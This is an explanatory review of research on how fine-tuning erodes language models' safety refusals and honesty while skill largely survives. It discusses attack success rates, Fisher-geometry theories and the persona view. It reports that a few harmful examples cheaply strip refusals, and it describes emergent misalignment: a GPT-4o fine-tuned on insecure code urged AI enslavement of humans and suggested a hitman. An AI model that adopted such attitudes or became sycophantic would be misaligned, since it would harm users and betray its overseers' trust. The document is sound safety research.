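# Why fine-tuning can change a language model's values and manner while its technical skill survives

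## What can change and what can stay the same when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering customers or tutoring schoolchildren, and researchers use it to study how training shapes behaviour. It often changes behaviour outside the intended job too. After training on a few thousand harmless examples, a model may solve mathematics and programming problems about as well as before but answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse, or agree with users who are plainly wrong. Researchers disagree about why the change is so uneven. Part of the disagreement is about what the measurements can prove, so this section begins with how developers build and test an assistant.

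### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT in stages. In pretraining, the model is given an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, including grammar, facts, programming languages, and a good deal about poisons and fraud. But pretraining does not give the model a manner of answering. Given a question, a purely pretrained model may continue with five more questions, because web pages often list questions one after another.

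Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two techniques developers most commonly used at the time to turn such a predictor into an assistant. One is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. With human feedback, the ratings are based on which answers people prefer. For code, they can instead come from a program that checks whether the code runs. During this training the assistant learns to follow instructions, refuse requests for malware, and keep a certain tone.

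Customers can fine-tune models too. A company that keeps its model's weights private can still sell fine-tuning through an API (a programming interface). The customer uploads example conversations, the company trains the model on them, and the customer can then use the altered model but never receives its weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering or planning such a service. Anyone can also download an open model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, and fine-tune it themselves.

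Most of this customer training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given example answers. Each example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. With θ for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them, training looks for the change that makes the target answers most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

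The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the *m* new examples. It has no term for preserving the model's earlier refusals, honesty or tone. It also has no term for preserving its skill in algebra, so the loss alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning can change a model's values and manner while its technical skill survives.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a layer's weight matrix *W* with *W + BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* with an inner dimension of 32 together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Papers often contrast "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) with "LoRA" in their tables, although LoRA training is usually supervised too. In those tables, "SFT" means supervised training that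 changes all the weights.

At any point during training, developers can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model as it is then. Checkpoints let researchers study the effects of fine-tuning by putting the same questions to copies saved before and after it.

### Testing competence and testing conduct

Competence here means performance on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as maths, code and knowledge tests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it with school science questions, yes-or-no questions about short passages, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The score is the percentage of answers that are correct. For code, a program checks the model's answer by running it against prepared test cases.

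Conduct covers normative and relational behaviour. Normative behaviour is what a model refuses, admits, discloses or recommends, judged against the values its developers trained it to show. Relational behaviour is how it treats the person it talks to, including its tone, familiarity and willingness to disagree. Sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, is a relational fault, though it can look like ignorance. For example, a model may answer Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia but give way to a user who insists it is Sydney, and a knowledge test would not detect this fault.

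Tests of conduct have no answer key, so a person, or more often another model, grades the free-form replies. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the company's policy, the request and a scoring guide, and had it grade each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies graded 5. Other groups report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. To test for sycophancy, an experimenter can include a false belief in the user's message and have the grader record whether the reply affirms or corrects it.

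Qi and colleagues compared their grader with human raters on 400 replies. Agreement was high on whether a reply was harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but moderate on the full five-point scale (0.54). A simpler method, searching replies for phrases like "I'm sorry", did worse on the examples they inspected. In one, a user asked for a forum post promoting a sure-fire betting system and the model instead wrote one about gambling responsibly, but the search flagged the reply as harmful. Large shifts in a conduct score are therefore believable, but small ones may be noise from the grader.

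### What a dissociation proves

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes an assistant on its own support transcripts. Before the training, the model solves 70 of 100 coding problems and agrees with 12 of 100 false beliefs that users state. Afterwards, it still solves 70 of the problems but agrees with 24 of the false beliefs.

This is a dissociation, meaning that one group of abilities or behaviours changes while another stays nearly the same. It does not by itself show that coding and candour depend on separate mechanisms inside the model, only one of which was affected by the training. Neuropsychologists, who study what brain injuries destroy and what they spare, have argued over this inference for seventy years. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) follows the argument from Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed patients with damage to the temporal lobes who had become worse at telling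 things apart by sight. Teuber warned that even if their sense of touch were unaffected, this might show only that sight is the more vulnerable of the two. In 1988, Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern does not require a separate brain system for each kind of word. Shallice called it a resource artefact. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives an everyday example: many people can walk normally but hardly run, although both use the same legs and lungs, because a body working at half capacity can still manage walking.

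The tests themselves can produce the same illusion. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, on experiments that disturb the brain with magnetic pulses, lists as one pitfall that one task may be less sensitive than the other. In the invented example, perhaps most of the 70 problems were easy and most of the other 30 were far too hard. A real loss of coding skill would then barely change the score, while many of the replies to false beliefs might have been close to going either way even before fine-tuning.

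Teuber's remedy was the double dissociation, which requires two interventions, one that harms A but spares B and another that does the reverse. A famous example comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat a string of six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could not reliably repeat two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case contradicted the leading theory of the time, which held that everything entering long-term memory passes through short-term memory first, and psychologists moved towards theories with a separate route.

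*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves why a double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose that one quantity *p*, such as the health of a shared system, determines both scores, and that neither score ever falls when *p* rises. If patient 2 scores higher than patient 1 on the first task, *p* must be higher in patient 2. If patient 2 also scores lower on the second task, *p* must be lower in patient 2. This is a contradiction, so a single quantity cannot explain both scores. Shallice saw that the comparison has to be made between patients on each task. Showing that each patient does better on a different task is not enough, because one mildly and one severely damaged patient can produce that pattern from a single system if one skill holds up for a while and then collapses while the other declines steadily.

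For the company's assistant, the missing half of the evidence would be a second round of fine-tuning, from the same checkpoint, that lowered the coding score while the model still affirmed 12 false beliefs in 100. That result would rule out the explanation that fine-tuning causes one general kind of damage, which affects conduct sooner than coding skill.

Even a double dissociation would not reveal separate parts. Chater and Ganis took a small memory circuit of seven logic gates that does two jobs, passing its input along or holding on to the last value, and broke it in thirty different ways. Five of the breaks destroyed only the first job, nine only the second, and sixteen both. This is a double dissociation, yet no part of the circuit serves only one job. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026), a recent restatement of the objection, cites a long literature in which distributed networks produce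 double dissociations without separable components, and a language model is a distributed network. Davies's view that a double dissociation shifts the balance of support between theories, but does not settle the matter by deduction, seems right for language models too.

The analogy with brain injury is also limited because fine-tuning can add components to a model, whereas neuropsychologists assume that an injury can only remove or impair components of the mind. The company's assistant may have lost some of its capacity to correct people, or it may have kept all of it and acquired a competing habit of agreement. The rise from 12 to 24 would look the same in either case. Unlike neurologists, however, model researchers can return to the original checkpoint and fine-tune it differently as often as they like.

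### The finding of 2023 and what followed

A 2023 study by Qi and colleagues made this an active field. Much of it concerned deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. More surprisingly, harmless data also raised the rate. After a single pass of training on Alpaca, a widely used public set of everyday instructions and answers, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another harmless set, had a somewhat smaller effect on both. The team used the same system prompt before and after training, so a change of instructions cannot account for the increases.

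Fine-tuning did affect skill, however. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, dropped from 8.00 to 6.68 after the Alpaca training. Because the test grades free-form replies, the score reflects both competence and manner, and it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from each. A version of the model that the team trained on a hundred harmful examples did better than the original on some legal tasks and worse on others.

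Later experiments come closer to showing safety behavior change while skill stays the same. In Kimi-Audio, one of the spoken-input models covered in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless training raised the success rate of harmful requests by 53 percentage points and lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by 5. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples; its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 65.3%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but blind guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the model lost less than a tenth of its margin over chance.

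One comparison in the same study resembles a double dissociation, with shorter training appearing to hurt refusal more and longer training appearing to hurt knowledge more. Guo and colleagues gave Llama some extra refusal training and then fine-tuned all its weights on Alpaca. With 100 examples, attack success reached 85.7% and MMLU fell to 52.5%. With 5,000, attack success was lower, at 74.8%, and MMLU was much worse, at 30.6%. But the lower attack success doesn't necessarily mean that refusal was less damaged, because a model needs some competence to carry out a harmful request. The rate can fall because the model has become more careful or because it has become worse at writing. When longer training failed to raise their harmfulness rates any further, Qi and colleagues suspected that it was making all the model's answers worse, including the harmful ones. The proof about a single quantity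 therefore does not apply to attack success rates.

The evidence that fine-tuning can change conduct while skill survives is good, at least in small and medium-sized models. This particular case for a double dissociation, in which the reverse also happens, is weak. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training, or training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Researchers have since proposed more explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) separates those based on the model, for instance that safety training affects only the first few words of a reply or a sparse set of weights, from those based on the content of the new data. A full account also has to cover the side effects of training a model to be warm, and emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on one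 narrow kind of bad example. The training objective protects neither the old skill nor the old conduct, so the account must also explain why conduct changes when skill does not.

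## First view: conduct depends on a small part of the model that is easily disturbed

A model's skill comes mostly from pretraining, and it learns to refuse requests later, during safety training on far less text. Guo and colleagues describe safety training as solving a routing problem, in which the model already represents a request for malware as harmful and learns to send such requests to a refusal instead of an answer. If this routing depends on a few directions in the weights and knowledge depends on many, a modest change to all the weights could break the routing while barely affecting the knowledge.

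Pruning experiments make this view plausible. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Boyi Wei and colleagues, who found that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. But Wei's team chose those weights for their importance to safety. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target them, so anyone who holds this view also has to explain why fine-tuning would disturb them.

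### Measuring how concentrated a behaviour is

The roughly eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moves this point. A direction in the space is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Fisher information measures how much a small move in each direction changes the model's answers.

To estimate it, Guo and colleagues took *N* prompts $x_i$, each with a target answer $y_i$. For refusal, the prompts were harmful requests and the targets were refusals. For skill, they were questions from SciQ, a set of school science questions, with the correct answers. For each pair they computed a gradient,

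$$g_i=\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the log-probability of the target answer rises as that weight increases. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average of each gradient multiplied by itself:

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

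For any direction *v* of length one, $v^\top\hat F v$ is the average of $(g_i\cdot v)^2$, which is the mean squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the target answers change as the weights move along *v*. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the mean squared rates along them. Guo and colleagues measure sharpness by the top eigenvalue, λ₁, which belongs to the most sensitive direction. Because the eigenvalues are squared rates, if λ₁ is 100 and λ₂ is 1, a small step along the first direction typically changes the log-probabilities about ten times as much as an equal step along the second.

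A single matrix for all eight billion weights would be impossibly large, so the team made a separate one for each weight matrix in each layer. They then asked what share of the sensitivity the top *k* directions account for:

$$R(k)=\frac{S_k}{S_{64}}$$

Here $S_k$ is the sum of the *k* largest eigenvalues of each Fisher matrix, added up over the whole model. *R*(1) would be 1 if one direction in each matrix accounted for all the sensitivity, and about 0.016 if 64 directions shared it equally.

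In Llama, before any extra safety training, *R*(1) was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for science questions. The gap was widest near the output, with figures of 0.718 and 0.223 in the second-to-last layer. Across the whole model, the gap narrows quickly as more directions are included, with *R*(5) at 0.657 for refusals and 0.516 for science questions. The same team also estimated the number of directions that stand out from the rest, at 8 for safety and 11 for utility. So refusal is more concentrated than science knowledge, but "a few directions against many" overstates the difference.

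Part of the gap may also come from the test material. Refusals tend to open with much the same apology, so a hundred of them will have similar gradients, which produce a concentrated Fisher matrix regardless of how the model organises its safety. Answers to a hundred science questions have less in common. A better test would compare the refusals with replies to a hundred harmless prompts that all receive the same stock answer.

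Guo and colleagues then tracked sharpness through training. They trained Llama on about 10,000 extra safety examples, which lowered the sharpness of refusal roughly 100-fold in most layers, and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the final layer, measured in the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward part (the part that processes each token separately). As a control, they trained another copy of Llama on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Its final-layer sharpness, measured on the science questions, rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the routing of refusals fragile again while leaving the geometry of knowledge mostly unchanged.

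The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team measured it after the 100 examples, when the model had already stopped refusing many requests. Just before the collapse, their measurements showed refusal in an unusually flat and supposedly stable state. High sharpness at the end can't explain why the first few updates did so much damage.

The empirical Fisher matrix also tends to grow when a model stops giving the target answer. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the first word of a refusal. The gradient with respect to that word's output score is then 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. If the probability drops to 0.5, the gradient rises to 0.5. The matrix uses the square of the gradient, which is now 2,500 times as large. Some of the increase may therefore be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The team's patching experiment is better evidence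 that the late layers matter, because copying final-layer activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one largely restored the preference for refusing.

Trying to reduce sharpness directly gave mixed results. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) is a training method that steers towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights matter less, so it should limit the damage if sharpness is the cause. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with a little extra safety training, attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time after ordinary training of all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, and 18.7% of the time with ASAM. In the corresponding version of Llama, ASAM reduced the rate only from 85.7% to 77.6%. ASAM also preserved more knowledge, so it may simply have changed both models less.

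### What harmless training did to refusal and knowledge

The behavioural results don't depend on this geometry. Guo and colleagues started from three versions of each model, which were the developer's release, one trained on 256 extra safety examples ("Align-256"), and one trained on about 10,000 ("Align-10k"). They fine-tuned each version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either changing all the weights (full fine-tuning) or using LoRA. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took five passes in batches of 20, or only 25 updates to the weights.

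In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the MMLU score, both in per cent and averaged over two runs.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 / 68.6 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 2.4 / 68.2 | 71.2 / 28.0 | 44.8 / 65.3 |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0.0 / 66.5 | 85.7 / 52.5 | 24.5 / 67.5 | 74.8 / 30.6 | 58.8 / 64.5 |
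| Llama, Align-10k | 0.0 / 63.1 | 59.6 / 47.2 | 11.0 / 65.3 | 67.6 / 27.6 | 31.2 / 63.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 4.5 / 74.2 | 57.9 / 50.6 | 9.1 / 71.7 |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0.0 / 74.0 | 72.4 / 70.9 | 0.1 / 74.1 | 69.4 / 49.3 | 21.2 / 71.6 |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0.0 / 73.7 | 67.5 / 68.7 | 2.5 / 73.8 | 57.6 / 48.5 | 16.7 / 70.5 |

Llama lost considerable general utility under full fine-tuning, although Guo and colleagues describe such losses as mild. A hundred examples cut the released model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, a loss of nearly a third of its margin over chance. After 5,000 examples, it did barely better than guessing. The Llama that had trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% on SciQ, which more than doubled its error rate. Its sharpness on those questions rose only 1.2-fold, so sharpness is a poor guide to how much skill a model has lost.

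LoRA separated refusal from skill much more cleanly. In the Align-256 version of Llama, training on 100 examples raised attack success from 0 to 24.5% without lowering the MMLU score (66.5 before, 67.5 after). The Align-10k version showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. But the researchers had just given both models extra refusal training. In the models as released, LoRA on 100 examples slightly lowered attack success. The released Llama lost much of its refusal only with 5,000 examples, and its MMLU score then fell by about three points. The released Qwen lost very little of its refusal even with 5,000 examples.

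Among the full fine-tuning results, Qwen's best support the claim that refusal can fail long before knowledge does. In its Align-256 version, attack success rose from 0 to 72.4% while MMLU fell by three points. Heavy training damaged both refusal and knowledge. The pattern is far clearer with LoRA's limited updates and in Qwen, the sturdier of the two models, than in the headline Llama result.

The loss of refusal also occurred in several variations of the experiment. A hundred examples from Dolly had much the same effect on both models as a hundred from Alpaca. The team also tried a Llama whose safety training used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Its attack success rate rose from 0 to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the 10,000 extra safety examples had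 raised Llama's rate of safe replies from 44.8% to 90.5%, and 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. Choosing the harmless examples least likely to conflict with safety reduced the loss of refusal but didn't prevent it.

None of these results shows that refusal has directions of its own. Guo and colleagues measured how concentrated the sensitive directions are for safety and for knowledge, but did not test whether they are the same directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the dominant directions in which helpful and harmful training had moved the weights, and found that they overlapped strongly. It concluded that these directions serve learning in general, and that filtering out the safety-relevant part of an update would suppress useful learning too. It left open whether other directions might be specific to safety.

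That finding rules out the simplest version of this view, in which safety occupies a separate part of the model that engineers could protect. It is still compatible with a weaker version, in which a few directions matter a great deal for refusal and also take part in most new learning, while knowledge survives because it depends on many more directions. This overlap would help explain why harmless training so often affects refusal.

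### How training reaches the sensitive directions

If refusal depends on a small part of the model, it is puzzling that fine-tuning disturbs it so easily, because the smaller that part is, the less a random change to the weights should affect it. Suppose refusal depends on *d* directions out of *n*, and fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. On average, only *d/n* of the squared length of that move falls within the sensitive directions. With *d* at 100 and *n* at three billion, that is one part in 30 million. Springer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the expected harm to safety is tiny.

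Random changes do seem to be harmless. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared the weight change from a harmless instruction fine-tune with two random changes that matched its size in every part of the model. The fine-tune's change raised the rate of harmful replies in Korean, as scored by an automatic safety classifier, by 14.1 points. The random changes moved it by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero, so size alone can't explain the increase. At a quarter of its strength, the fine-tune's change still raised the rate by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the task score. This fits the idea that real fine-tuning shifts the weights in a direction that refusal is especially sensitive to, although the researchers treated these tests as exploratory.

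Springer and colleagues offer an account of how training gets there even when it sets off in a safe direction. They start with a model θ\* and define its quality at a behaviour as the average log-probability it gives to ideal replies. They then assume that the starting model is already ideal. Under that assumption, the loss from changing the weights by Δθ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the old replies and the new ones. For small changes it is approximately

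$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta .$$

*F* is again a Fisher matrix, but with answers drawn from the model itself instead of fixed targets. The argument requires three conditions, which the team collectively calls the Alignment Instability Condition.

The first is low-rank sensitivity. A small number *d* of the eigenvalues of *F* are large and the rest add up to almost nothing, so only the part of a move along those *d* directions is harmful. *P* is the operation that keeps this part and discards the rest.

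The second condition is initial orthogonality. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss, *g*(θ), determines each training step. At the start, *Pg*(θ\*) is close to zero, so the first step is almost orthogonal to all the directions that refusal depends on. An engineer who checked only this step would conclude that the training was safe.

The third, curvature coupling, concerns what happens next. In the idealised case of very small steps, training follows the path *dθ/dt = −g(θ)*. But the gradient changes as the weights move. Differentiating the path a second time gives an acceleration of ∇*g*(θ)*g*(θ), where ∇*g* is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time *t*, the weights have moved by

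$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g(\theta^*)+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*)+O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, because of the second condition. Curvature coupling gives the next term a component in those directions. Weighted by how much each direction matters, this component has a size of at least γ*t*²/2 for some positive number γ. The loss is half the square of that movement, so it should grow like γ²*t*⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. This smooth curve stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply, which is how Springer and colleagues explain safety failures that appear sudden.

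An invented model with two weights shows the mechanism at work. Let *x* matter for the new task and *y* for refusal, with both starting at 0 and a refusal loss of ½λ*y*². Let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2+c\,x\,y .$$

At the start, the slope of this loss in the *y* direction is *cx* = 0, so the first step changes only *x*. As the model learns the task, *x* grows to about *t* and the slope in *y* becomes about *ct*. Changing the refusal weight *y* now reduces the loss, so training pushes *y* away from 0 to roughly −*ct*²/2, which makes the refusal loss λ*c*²*t*⁴/8.

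This is a clear account of how harmless training could affect refusal. Springer and colleagues also claim that the loss is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their proof doesn't show this. Its lower bound on the loss has an error term of order *t*³, while the effect it is meant to establish is of order *t*⁴. The theorem covers only small *t*, where *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ (ten times as large at *t* = 0.1), so the error term can outweigh the effect.

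A slight change to the two-weight model shows that this can matter. If refusal depends on *y* + (*c*/2)*x*² instead of on *y* alone, the Fisher matrix at the starting point is unchanged and all three conditions still hold. But the safe settings of the weights here lie along a curve that training happens to follow. Training moves *x* to about *t* and *y* to about −*ct*²/2, so the two terms cancel and the fourth-power loss disappears.

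An appendix to the paper partly allows for this by letting the sensitive directions rotate during training. The result then holds only if γ is larger than a term for the rotation. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ in any real model, because doing so takes too much computation, so nobody knows how often this condition is met.

### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

Springer and colleagues checked the first of their conditions using 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that a few eigenvalues dominate the Fisher matrices of the models they studied. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and compared the resulting weight changes with the sensitive directions. They computed an overlap score on a compressed version of the weights. For a weight change Δ*W* and Fisher matrix *F*, the score is essentially Δ*W*ᵀ*F*Δ*W*. A high score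 means that training moved the model in directions that matter for safe replies.

For full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated ordinary datasets from those containing dangerous medical or financial advice. It failed on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they tended to break safety. Fine-tuning on those examples raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. Yet the selected examples had an overlap score similar to that of harmless data. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. The team suspects that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture.

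The paper also states that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of its results contradict this. After LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or grade-school mathematics, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10, compared with 1.11 before. Training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63. If gradient descent generally made models more harmful, one would expect at least some increase in both.

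Deployed models vary even more. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and versions they adapted themselves under controlled conditions. They ran both general safety tests and tests specific to those fields. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes, but the same model frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others.

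Smaller comparisons of medical models show the same pattern. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, the II-Medical models did worse than the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at eight billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion, so the larger size didn't prevent the drop. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety consistently improved in one medical model, UltraMedical, and fell in three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. These models differ from their originals in many ways, and their developers may have included safety examples in the training data, so the comparisons are weak evidence about what causes the changes. They are still good evidence that specialising a model doesn't have to make it less safe.

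The geometric account could explain some of the disagreement between tests. Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a collection of separate skills, each with its own sensitive directions, so one fine-tune could damage one skill and spare another. But their framework can't explain improvement, because it assumes that the starting model is already ideal and so counts any change in its replies as a loss. By this definition, a medical model that learned to refuse dangerous requests more often would have suffered "alignment degradation". They offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still makes the starting model the best among nearby models.

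Training settings also matter. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety, and attribute much of the harm to poor choices such as an unsuitable learning rate. The large gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' table also shows how much depends on the method. The evidence supports the claim that refusal is often easier to disturb than knowledge, and a developer can't assume that refusal will survive fine-tuning. Both the experiments and the gap in the proof count against the much stronger claim that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety.

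### Tone and honesty

Another limit of this view is that these studies support it with evidence about refusal, and better measurements of refusal wouldn't change that. Guo and colleagues estimated the geometry of safety from harmful requests paired with refusals, then scored whether the model complied. Springer and colleagues used safe replies for their estimate and 520 harmful requests for their test. Refusal suits this kind of study because it's close to a yes-or-no choice, which a model often makes in its first few words. Guo and colleagues found that starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate on one fine-tuned Llama from 59.6% to 2.1%.

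Other kinds of conduct are less uniform than refusal. Correcting a user's false belief takes relevant knowledge and a different response each time. Warmth can affect every sentence of a reply. Neither has an obvious equivalent of the stock refusal, so there is little reason to expect the same concentration near the output. Researchers could test this by computing *R*(1) for honest corrections, or for friendly and neutral versions of the same answer. If corrections turned out to be as diffuse as science knowledge, the view could not explain why a model flatters its users more after fine-tuning but still scores well on knowledge tests.

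The mathematics also describes how far a model's replies move, but not what they move towards. Damage to a routing mechanism explains the loss of refusals more naturally than it explains a new habit, such as praising every idea the user has. Springer and colleagues extend their account to emergent misalignment, and under full fine-tuning their overlap scores for risky financial advice and bad medical advice resembled the score for openly harmful data. But they tested the resulting models with harmful requests, so they again mostly measured the loss of refusal. A high overlap score suggests that safe replies may change a great deal, but it doesn't indicate whether the model will start recommending reckless investments, agreeing with everything it's told, or refusing questions it used to answer.

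## Second view: the training data changes the character the model takes on

On the second view, pretraining teaches a model to write as many characters, including the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning changes which character answers. The model learns these characters because, to predict the next line of a forum argument, it has to keep track of what each participant knows, wants and sounds like. To predict the next line of a novel, it may have to do the same for a murderer. On this view, technical skill survives fine-tuning because all the characters share it. The model draws on the same chemistry whether it is writing as a kind pharmacist or a cruel one. A change of character could also explain new habits, such as flattering users or wishing them harm.

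### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim to have originated it. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate diverse "personas" based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Later training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and aims to the character, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the underlying model.

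To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give this answer to this message. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning works like updating a probability on new evidence. For two characters $c_1$ and $c_2$, and *m* training examples with messages $u_i$ and answers $a_i$, the odds after training would be

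$$\frac{P(c_1\mid D)}{P(c_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p(a_i\mid u_i,c_1)}{p(a_i\mid u_i,c_2)},$$

where *D* is the whole dataset. Suppose a malicious programmer starts out a million times less probable than an honest one, and each of 6,000 flawed programs is just 1% likelier to come from the malicious one. The product is 1.01 to the power of 6,000, or about 10²⁶, which overwhelms the starting odds. A hint too faint to notice in any single example could therefore change the character over a whole dataset. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows the logic.

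Some of the experiments cited for this view are hard to explain in any other way. In one, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, as it would if it had learned a fact about a character and then played the part. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker would.

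The bird example also shows that the explanation of why skill survives is incomplete. "38 states" would be wrong on a knowledge test, even if the model could still produce the modern figure in another role. Characters differ in what they know as well as in how they behave. Flawed code could come from a malicious expert or an honest beginner, and a model that took on the beginner's character should do worse on coding tests. On this view, then, skill should survive only when the new character is as able as the old one.

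### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence for a change of character comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AIs, it might reply that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The team named this emergent misalignment.

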